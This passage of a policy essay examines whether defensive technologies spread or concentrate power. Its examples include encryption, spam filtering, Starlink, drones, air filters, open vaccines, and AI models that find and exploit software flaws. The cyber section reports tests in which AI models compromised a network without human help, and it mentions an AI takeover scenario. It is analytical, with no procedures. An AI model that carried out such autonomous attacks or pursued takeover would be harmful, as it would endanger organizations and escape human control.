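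Tom Davidson asks whether a gap like this could really open up in another Forethought essay, *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). In recent history, rich countries have grown at roughly steady rates. If two countries grow at the same steady rate, their relative sizes stay the same. After AGI, a country could use its output to build more AI systems and robots, which would produce more output, which would pay for still more of them. Growth might then speed up as an economy got larger. Davidson represents this with the formula

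*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*)

where *Y*₀ is a country's starting output, *t* is time and *k* sets the pace. Under this formula, a country twice as large grows twice as fast. If two countries start with outputs of 2 and 1 and *k* is 0.01 per year, their ratio is 3 to 1 after 25 years, 6 to 1 after 40 and 51 to 1 after 49. In year 50 the larger country's output would become infinite, so some physical limit would have to slow it down before then.

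Davidson calls the essay speculative and raises several objections himself. One is that when countries trade freely, growth speeds up across the whole trading bloc. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so the other three-quarters could form a bloc and outgrow it. A country or bloc would need more than half of world output to pull away from the rest. Davidson finds it plausible that a country leading in AI could reach that share, since Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution. No country makes everything it needs, so breaking off trade would be expensive, but he thinks a leader might accept a short setback in exchange for lasting dominance.

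Davidson finds copying a more serious obstacle. The leader has to discover new technologies, while others can buy the products, take them apart, hire people who know how they work, or steal the designs. He expects the most valuable uses of American AI to involve factories and workers in other countries. An AI system might tell German workers how to build better robots, and those robots would then be in Germany. To prevent this, a government would have to stop its own companies from making profitable sales.

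Potential partners might also refuse to cooperate for fear of being left behind later. If 51 of 100 equal participants join together and outgrow the other 49, 26 of the 51 can do the same to the remaining 25. Anyone who foresaw this might prefer a rule against leaving people behind. Davidson doubts that this fear would stop a single government or a bloc with a shared ideology.

He tentatively concludes that the leading AI country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a determined and well-coordinated effort to prevent copying. Without such an effort, its lead might shrink. A leader that reached the limits of technology would stop growing, and the others could catch up.

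Unclaimed resources in space could make the lead permanent. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches Earth. If a country had 90 percent of world output and claimed the same share of the solar system's energy, its rivals could later match its technology and still have only a tenth of the energy. Davidson isn't sure whether a country could take a much larger share of space than its share of the economy.

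Davidson deliberately sets aside whether other countries would use force to stop the leader. A commenter on the LessWrong version of his essay thinks even a small nation with a large head start could outgrow everyone else if the rest of the world didn't attack it or impose a very strong embargo. Defensive technology would protect the countries that had fallen behind, but it would also keep them from successfully using force against the leader while its lead was still small enough to reverse. They would have to rely on an embargo, which requires many countries to give up profitable trade at the same time.

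### Change without conquest

Lasting defenses could preserve pluralism even if they froze an unequal distribution of power. Ten powers with very unequal shares of the galaxy could each have their own laws and way of life, and none could impose its own on the others. One percent of the Milky Way would be at least a billion stars, which is a lot for a community that mainly wants to be left alone. A small share is a bigger drawback for people who care about what happens elsewhere. If one power tortured its inhabitants, the others could only protest, offer bribes or refuse to trade.

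Political change can also happen without conquest. The Soviet Union had thousands of nuclear weapons and was about as safe from invasion as any state has ever been, yet it broke up into fifteen countries in 1991. Spain began its transition to democracy after Francisco Franco died in 1975, without the involvement of a foreign army. In the summer and autumn of 1989, large numbers of East Germans left through Hungary and Czechoslovakia, and their exodus helped bring down a government that had built a wall to keep them in.

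MacAskill accepts this point. In another footnote to *Better Futures*, he writes that strongly defended ownership of territory would not by itself amount to lock-in, because ideas could still spread without territory changing hands. His larger worry is that advanced technology could also block these other routes to change. Franco's death opened the way to reform in Spain, but a ruler whose mind ran on a computer might never die. MacAskill imagines Stalin filling the army, the police and the Politburo with copies of himself. He also thinks that people who could design the minds of the next generation could make sure it approved of the existing order, leaving the government with little need for police. So defenses against outsiders would probably freeze a society's values only if something else also prevented change from within.

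The economist Robin Hanson doubts that such a combination is likely. In his Overcoming Bias blog post *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a review of MacAskill's earlier book *What We Owe the Future* (2022), he argues that immortality guarantees neither stable values nor control of the world. Cities, nations and clubs can outlive their members by centuries, but their values often change greatly. Software doesn't age as bodies do, but programmers keep changing it, and it stops working properly if nobody maintains it. Biologists long thought individual bacteria were immortal, yet bacteria compete constantly.

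Hanson finds only one route to a permanent takeover in the book, in which a single AI very quickly becomes more capable than all of humanity, and he is skeptical of that too. Even if that happened, he expects the winner would face competition from alien civilizations in roughly a billion years.

Hanson's examples are a good reason to doubt that a regime could keep its values unchanged for millions of years. They are less relevant to who owns the stars, because the heirs of the first settlers could come to believe quite different things and still own everything their ancestors claimed. And if a bad regime lasted a billion years, its eventual end would make little difference to the people who had lived under it.

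Some people who take lock-in seriously admit that the case for it is incomplete. Holden Karnofsky has argued that this could be the most important century in history, partly because it might produce societies that stay stable for billions of years. But in the Cold Takes post *Weak point in "most important century"*, he names lock-in as one of the weakest parts of that argument and calls his own main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy".

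A reader of MacAskill's summary, *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, asked whether immortal powers with conflicting values would keep fighting, continuing natural selection among them. Selection probably would continue if attack stayed worthwhile. Under strong defense, powers could still compete by growing faster, attracting migrants or winning converts. But growth would matter less once they had claimed everything within reach, and migration and persuasion would depend on what each ruler allowed.

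Ending conquest would also prevent a great deal of harm. MacAskill describes the crusade that Pope Innocent III launched in 1209 against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France. It killed about 200,000 of them over twenty years, and the sect had disappeared from Europe by 1350. If the Cathars' towns and castles had been impossible to take, the sect might still exist. An invasion can end a terrible regime, as Vietnam's did in Cambodia, but the stronger side is not especially likely to govern better. Conquest is therefore an unreliable means of reform, and its loss would be serious mainly where the existing order is so bad that almost any replacement would be an improvement.

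### What matters when the defense arrives

Timing matters a great deal in the example of the two powers growing at 3 and 30 percent. If a perfect and permanent defense becomes available to both, and they reach the limits of growth soon afterward, their shares will stop changing.

| Year in which their shares freeze | Faster power's share | Slower power's share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 76% | 24% |
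| 10 | 91% | 9% |
| 20 | 99% | 1% |

The technology is the same in every row, but in year 0 it protects two equals from each other, and in year 20 it protects an overwhelming lead. While the gap is growing, it is better to develop defenses as early as possible. If the slower power is catching up by copying, a later freeze leaves the two more equal. The worst time for a permanent defense to arrive is when one side's lead is at its peak.

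In *How to make the future better*, MacAskill suggests delaying large-scale use of space resources and the settlement of other star systems, to keep options open. A delay would give laggards time to catch up and everyone time to agree on a fair division. But somebody would have to enforce it against any country or company that wanted to start early. Hanson thinks, as he writes in his review, that central powers strong enough to limit competition between nations are one of the likelier causes of values becoming fixed. An international body that could keep everyone out of space for a century would also be well placed to decide who went first.

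Defense can preserve pluralism over a very long time only if power is widely spread when the defense becomes effective and no single power is on course to outgrow the rest. The defense must also leave room for change within each power by allowing people to leave, argue with one another and replace their rulers. The same defense preserves domination if one power already holds nearly everything, or if ten equal powers each have a ruler whom nobody can remove.

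## Whom do today's defensive technologies help most?

Defenses that last for millions of years are speculative, but people already use several technologies that supporters of d/acc would count as defensive. To work out who gains from each, it helps to ask what it costs to start using, who can operate it, whom it protects against, and whom the user depends on. A device can be cheap, easy to use and effective, and still leave its owner dependent on a single company.

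### Encryption

Encrypted messaging apps are free, and anyone with a phone can use one. Encryption gives users a very large mathematical advantage over eavesdroppers. A phone encrypts a message in a fraction of a second, but a 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, and a machine that tested a billion billion of them every second would need about ten trillion years to try them all. Each extra bit in the key doubles the eavesdropper's work while adding almost none for the user.

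Attackers therefore go after the person or the phone. In Britain, people who refuse a lawful order to hand over a key can go to prison for up to two years, or five in cases involving national security or child sexual abuse. Kidnappers can force people to hand over a key without a court order. Spyware reads messages on the phone itself, where the owner has to be able to read them. In 2019, customers of the Israeli company NSO Group used its Pegasus spyware against about 1,400 WhatsApp users.

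Coercing or hacking people costs more per person than tapping a cable. Suppose a government can copy unencrypted messages for one cent a person but has to spend $1,000 to coerce or hack each person who uses encryption. Watching a million people then costs $10,000 without encryption and $1 billion with it. But the government can still watch ten known dissidents for $10,000. Encryption protects a whole population from routine surveillance much better than it protects an opponent whom the police have already identified.

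In *Future Imperfect*, the economist David Friedman predicted that cameras would watch more and more of the physical world while cryptography kept online life private. Buterin once hoped for this compromise but now thinks it is far from guaranteed, partly because so many websites require a login.

Users also depend on whoever supplies the app. In February 2025 Apple withdrew its strongest optional encryption for cloud backups from British users, after press reports that the government had secretly ordered the company to provide access. Russia blocked the messaging app Signal in 2024 and restricted calls on WhatsApp a year later. A supplier of well-designed encryption can't read its users' messages, so it has less power over them than a bank or an email provider does. But it can still leave the market or release an update that weakens the protection.

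### Email

Buterin points out that defenses against spam have left most email with a few large providers, even though email server software is free and anyone with an internet connection can in principle still run a server. These defenses work very well for recipients. Google said in 2023 that Gmail stopped more than 99.9 percent of spam, phishing and malware, and blocked nearly 15 billion unwanted messages a day.

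An email provider with a billion mailboxes can detect fraud more easily because the same message arrives in thousands of them at once, while a small server may receive only one copy. Providers also judge senders by their history, and a new server has none. Suppose a large provider receives mail from 1,000 unfamiliar servers. Fifty are honest and send 100 messages a day each, while the other 950 send 10,000 spam messages a day each. If the provider blocks all of them, its users lose 5,000 wanted messages a day and avoid 9.5 million unwanted ones. Most users would probably accept that trade, but the fifty honest operators can no longer reach them.

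Nobody wanted to drive out small mail servers. The large providers have since published clearer rules. Google and Yahoo have required bulk senders to authenticate their mail since 2024, and Microsoft introduced similar requirements in 2025. A small operator with enough skill and time can follow the rules, but the large providers still decide what reaches the inbox. They can also close accounts, and they have to answer court orders for the mail they store.

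Buterin would prefer to make spam expensive without identifying the sender. For example, a sender might deposit a tenth of a cent per message and lose it if the recipient reports spam. The honest server above would risk 10 cents a day, and the spammer would risk $10. Since the 1990s, computer scientists have proposed schemes that require senders to put up money or computing time, but none has become part of ordinary email. Such a scheme helps only if most people use it, and most people have little reason to because their spam filters already work.

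### Starlink

Just before Russian troops invaded Ukraine in February 2022, hackers disabled tens of thousands of modems on the Viasat satellite network. Within days Ukraine had its first terminals for Starlink, the satellite internet service run by Elon Musk's SpaceX. A terminal costs a few hundred dollars, and a soldier or a village doctor can set one up in minutes. Starlink kept hospitals, local governments and army units connected when Russian attacks cut cables and power lines. It can also protect people from their own rulers. In Iran, people have used smuggled terminals to get online when the government shut down the internet.

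Starlink's satellites cost billions of dollars, and SpaceX decides where they provide service. In September 2022, SpaceX did not provide the coverage near Crimea that Ukraine wanted for an attack on the Russian fleet. Elon Musk wrote in March 2025 that Ukraine's "entire front line would collapse" if he turned Starlink off, though he added that he would never do so. That July, a software failure interrupted service worldwide, including along the front, for about two and a half hours.

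Central control has also helped Ukraine. Russian troops had acquired Starlink terminals, and in February 2026 SpaceX and the Ukrainian government cut many of them off by limiting service to registered devices. They could not have done this with a technology that works without its maker's involvement, such as a rifle. Whether this power helps a small actor depends on which side the company takes.

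A competing network could reduce this dependence, but only a large state or bloc can easily pay for one. The European Union plans a network of about 290 satellites, called IRIS², at an expected cost of more than €10 billion. A small country could then choose between two suppliers or use both. That would be safer than having only one supplier, but still far from the village self-sufficiency Buterin wants.

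### Drones and interceptors

Ukraine's small attack drones cost a few hundred dollars each, and people can learn to fly them in weeks, so they come close to Quigley's amateur weapons. Volunteers have assembled many of them in workshops and apartments. The drones make it very dangerous to move troops or vehicles in the open, which has helped Ukraine hold off Russia, a country with more than three times its population. Russian forces captured less than 1 percent of Ukraine's territory in 2025, and enormous numbers of people died. At sea, remotely controlled boats helped Ukraine push Russia's Black Sea Fleet away from its western ports, although Ukraine had hardly any warships left.

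The same drones also protect Russian positions. Russia holds about a fifth of Ukraine, and Ukrainian troops trying to retake a village have to cross open ground under the same kind of surveillance. The advantage goes to whoever holds the ground, even an invader, as it did in northern France in 1914.

The economics of defending cities against air attack depend heavily on the interceptor. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research organization in Washington, estimated in 2025 that the Shahed, an Iranian-designed attack drone that Russia now builds itself, cost about $35,000. A modern Patriot interceptor costs about $4 million. If one interceptor destroys one drone, the offense-defense balance is less than 0.01, which heavily favors the attacker. Ukraine has developed small interceptor drones that cost a few thousand dollars. If it takes two of them at $2,500 each to bring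 down a Shahed, the balance is 7.

These price comparisons leave out the value of what the drone would have hit. Spending $4 million to save a $50 million power station is worthwhile as long as there are interceptors left. But Russia launched more than 6,000 long-range drones and decoys at Ukraine in July 2025, about ten times as many as the newest Patriot interceptors Lockheed Martin delivered in the whole year. Small, cheap interceptor drones let Ukraine save the expensive interceptors for ballistic missiles, which the drones can't catch.

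Even a small state with some of the world's best air defenses may need a patron. During Israel's twelve-day war with Iran in June 2025, the United States reportedly fired about 150 THAAD interceptors to help protect Israel. They cost nearly $13 million each, or almost $2 billion in total, and made up around a quarter of the American stock. Iran was able to strike back with missiles and cheap drones, but these did not keep Israeli and American aircraft out of its airspace, and Israel and the United States went to war with Iran again in February 2026.

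Small states have gained unevenly. Ukraine had tens of millions of people, an arms industry and foreign money, advantages most small countries lack. The unrecognized republic of Nagorno-Karabakh, with perhaps 150,000 people, had mountains and prepared defenses, but in 2020 Azerbaijan used Turkish and Israeli drones to destroy much of the armor and artillery protecting it. By 2024 the republic no longer existed. Even Ukraine's cheap drones rely heavily on Chinese parts, so China could make them much more expensive by restricting exports.

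### Who got the best AI for cyber defense?

In April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced an AI model, Claude Mythos Preview, that could find and exploit flaws in software better than all but the most skilled people. It did not release the model to the general public, but gave early access to eleven partner organizations, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software (Anthropic, *Project Glasswing*, 2026). The company expected similar abilities to spread soon to people who might misuse them, and wanted the defenders of the most important software to fix its flaws first. It offered up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security organizations.

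The choice of partners makes sense if the aim is to protect as many people as possible quickly. When Microsoft fixes a flaw, the many computers that install the update are protected from it. That June, Anthropic added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and health care. It estimated that a major attack on most partners could affect more than 100 million people, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). But choosing partners by how many people an attack could affect favors large organizations and rules out a village clinic.

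Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need access to the most advanced tools. At that point about 200 organizations had access or were due to get it. The software developer Simon Willison thought the danger might warrant a huge investment, but noted the bad news for "those of us who are not trusted partners". In October the company opened a broader program with three levels of access, but applicants still need a security team, and the company still decides who qualifies.

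### What a small attacker can now afford

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has measured how little human effort an attack could require. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with stronger security controls than the one in an earlier test and no deliberately planted way in. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, compromised it without human help in every run they completed, while an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

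Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the test network took five months to design, build and secure. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. The slightly older GPT-6 Astra needed 42.6 hours and $429. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost, someone with $10,000 could make nearly 60 attempts.

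Real attackers would face obstacles that the test left out. The institute had turned off the safeguards that OpenAI puts on the public version. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. Unlike a large bank, many small organizations don't pay people to watch their systems around the clock, so in this one respect the test was closer to their situation.

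The low cost could help defenders too. If a small company could run the same test on its own network, it would find its weaknesses for much less than a human specialist would charge. But it would need permission to use a version with reduced safeguards, and then it would have to fix the weaknesses.

Attackers can avoid the safeguards by using an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, found that the best of these, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. Mantell and Stewart (2026) gave the same figure in *The Epoch Brief* that October. The AI Security Institute had also found that the gap between open and closed models was smaller than the 6 to 10 months it measured in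 2025, but cautioned that this didn't predict whether open models would match more recent jumps, such as the one made by Mythos Preview.

If the same delay applied to Mythos Preview, the first defenders to receive it would have had until about October or November before anyone could download a comparable model. This head start helps an organization that can find and fix its flaws within six months, but not one that first hears about the problem after that.

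In September, software makers were issuing fixes at record rates without a comparable rise in attacks (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). Two months later, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The cause of the rise is uncertain, but the agency attributed the lower cost of attacking largely to widely available hacking software combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. The attackers exploited no new weaknesses. The agency thought AI mainly left less room for error to organizations that neglect basic precautions, which small organizations without technical staff are more likely to do.

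### Can small organizations fix flaws as fast?

AI has made software flaws much easier to find, so the speed of defense now depends mostly on how fast people can check and repair them. The May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the company's roughly 50 partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws in their software. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in a single version of its Firefox browser.

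Volunteers who maintain open-source software found it harder to keep up with reported flaws. Of an estimated 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to such projects, maintainers had fixed 75, or 14 percent. Some asked the company to report flaws more slowly because they needed time to write the repairs. Anthropic's business customers used a publicly available model to fix more than 2,100 flaws in the three weeks after the company released a security tool to them. The company thinks businesses were faster largely because they were repairing their own code, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers and careful private disclosure.

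These two numbers aren't directly comparable, because the 530 flaws were all serious and the company did not say how serious the 2,100 were. Many of the reports were also less than 90 days old, the usual wait before a flaw is made public, and the company probably missed some repairs that maintainers didn't announce. The figures come from a company that sells the tools. Still, the requests for a slower pace are good evidence that labor was short.

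A serious flaw took two weeks to fix on average. At that rate, a volunteer who has 20 flaws to fix one at a time would need 40 weeks, well beyond a head start of six or seven months. A company that assigns ten engineers to the same list could finish in four weeks. Open-source projects can also be fast if they have enough people. Developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most servers, patched more than a thousand flaws in October, according to the agency's chief, Richard Horne (quoted in Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Large companies employ many of those developers.

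Most small organizations don't write their own software, so their security depends on how soon they install other people's fixes. As in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, a clinic benefits when somebody else fixes a program it uses, but only once it has the update. *Six Months After Mythos, Here’s How AI Is Shaking Up Vulnerability Management* (Alspach, 2026) reports that many companies can take weeks or months to apply a fix. Its interviews with executives and security experts suggested that progress had been very uneven across the industry.

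Delaying software updates has become more dangerous because a fix can reveal the flaw it corrects. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes a controlled test in which an open-weight model produced working attacks on six versions of Firefox whose fixes hadn't yet reached users, for about $1,000 each. Automatic updates are therefore one of the most useful defenses a small organization can have. They usually cost nothing and need no expert, but they give the software's maker some control over the organization's computers.

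The evidence on speed is indirect, since none of these figures compares small and large organizations doing the same job. It suggests that small organizations can benefit from repairs to popular programs, but that those with custom or neglected software fall behind. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026) describes an onslaught of serious flaws that people called "Black October", and interprets reports of strained emergency responders as a sign that the system was working. That may be true of the internet as a whole, but a small company at the end of the responders' waiting list could still go bankrupt.

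David Chismon of the National Cyber Security Centre argued in September that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can, as Martin reported. He cited the security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that offensive problems are technical and defensive ones are political. A hospital that lets an AI alter its systems has to get approval, test the change and keep its patients safe, while an attacker whose AI crashes those systems loses nothing.

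Buterin suggests in *d/acc* that owners of equipment could be legally liable if an AI takes it over and uses it to cause a catastrophe. This would give owners a strong reason to secure their machines. Large companies can hire people to do that, but many small ones would have to shut down their systems or move them to a big cloud provider. Liability could then concentrate computing with large providers, much as spam concentrated email.

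Users of the best AI tools also depend on governments that can restrict those tools. On June 12, 2026, Anthropic received an American export-control order to stop foreign nationals from using two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company then suspended both models for all its customers, according to the CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order*. A hospital that had built its defense around either model would have lost access to it through no fault of its own. Nobody can take back an open-weight model that the hospital has already downloaded, but that model would be weaker, and attackers can download it too.

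### Clean air

An air filter comes closest to a defense without central control. People can build one, called a Corsi–Rosenthal box, by taping four or five ordinary furnace filters to a household fan. The parts cost about $60 to $100. A school with 30 classrooms could put two in each for about $5,000, and its students could build them. The owner needs electricity and occasional new filters, but many companies make the filters and none of them can switch the box off. The box works on any airborne virus, so nobody has to identify the virus first.

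The evidence that clean air prevents infection is encouraging but mixed. A study of more than 10,000 classrooms in Italy's Marche region in 2021 and 2022 found that students' risk of catching Covid was at least 74 percent lower in classrooms with mechanical ventilation. Only 316 classrooms had it, and they may have differed from the rest in other ways. A randomized trial in Australian homes for the elderly, published in 2024, placed either working or dummy filters in 135 residents' rooms and found no significant difference in respiratory infections overall. But the trial was small, and the residents also spent time in shared rooms, where the filters couldn't protect them.

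Buterin reported in *d/acc* that more people were recognizing the value of healthy indoor air, but adoption of air filters has been slow given how inexpensive they are. In a survey by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in early 2022, about 39 percent of public schools had replaced or upgraded their heating and ventilation systems since the pandemic began, and 28 percent used high-efficiency filters in classrooms. The federal government had given schools billions of dollars that they could spend on these improvements.

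One likely reason is that the person who pays for a filter gets only a small part of the benefit. Suppose a filter costs a café owner $200 a year and saves 500 customers an average of $2 each in illness costs. The filter is worth $1,000 to the customers, but they can't see that the air is cleaner, so they won't pay more for coffee and the owner has little reason to buy it. Cities solved a similar problem with drinking water through public waterworks and standards, which required governments to tax and regulate. Even when people can operate a defense on their own, it may take a government to get everybody to use it.

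### Open vaccines

Vaccines are harder to make and test than air filters. In 2020 a group of volunteers called RaDVaC published instructions for a nasal Covid vaccine that people with some laboratory skill could make themselves, and several members took it. The group never ran a large trial, so nobody knows how well it worked. Published instructions let people make a vaccine without the inventor's permission, but they still have to find out whether it is safe and effective.

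The Covid vaccine Corbevax is a better test of how much openness can achieve. Researchers at Texas Children's Hospital and Baylor College of Medicine developed it without patenting it and helped the Indian company Biological E produce it. It cost the Indian government about $2 a dose, and people in India received tens of millions of doses. The lack of a patent helped keep the vaccine cheap, but the project also needed a large manufacturer, clinical trials, regulatory approval and a government willing to order 300 million doses in advance.

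Afrigen, a company in Cape Town, used published information to make its own version of Moderna's mRNA vaccine as part of a World Health Organization program to spread the technology to poorer countries. Such work depends heavily on outside funders, who can withdraw their money for political reasons. In August 2025 the US health department canceled 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million.

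Buterin imagines a future in which any modern medical facility could make a new vaccine from public instructions within weeks. That would remove much of the dependence on large factories. But somebody would still have to test the vaccine on people, and few towns could do that alone.

### Who controls the supply

| Technology | Cost to start | Who can operate it | Protects against | User depends on |
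|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted messaging | Free with a phone | Almost anyone | Mass surveillance and thieves, but not coercion | App maker, app stores, network |
| Email filtering | Free to users, costly to build well | Large providers | Spam and fraud | The provider |
| Starlink | A few hundred dollars | Almost anyone | Cut cables and internet shutdowns | SpaceX |
| Small drones | A few hundred dollars | People with weeks of training | Advancing troops | Parts makers, many of them Chinese |
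| Patriot missiles | About $4 million a shot, plus launchers and radar | Trained military crews | Aircraft and missiles | A foreign supplier, for most countries |
| Leading AI for cyber defense | Low per test | Approved security teams | Attacks through software flaws | The AI company and its government |
| Room air filters | $60 to $100 | Almost anyone | Airborne disease | Electricity and many filter makers |
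| Open vaccines | A few dollars a dose, millions to develop | Manufacturers and clinics | A particular disease | Regulators, factories, funders |

How much power a technology gives its supplier depends more on whether the user receives an object or a continuing service than on the price. The maker of an air filter can't do anything to the filters it has already sold, while SpaceX can disconnect a terminal and an email provider can close an account. Email, Starlink and encrypted messaging are all cheap or free, yet they give their suppliers very different amounts of power.

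A few suppliers tend to dominate a defensive service when it works better at larger scale. A spam filter needs a lot of mail to learn from, a satellite network needs hundreds or thousands of satellites, and a leading AI model needs enormous computing power. Small actors can get protection from all of these, often more than they could build themselves, but they have little say in how the supplier runs them.

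Few of the technologies give people much protection from their own government. Encryption gives the most, and Starlink helps where the company is willing to serve people their government wants offline. Air filters need the least central control, but the threat they address is also the easiest to defend against, because a natural virus can't deliberately evade the filter, threaten its owner or pressure the manufacturer as a hostile state can.
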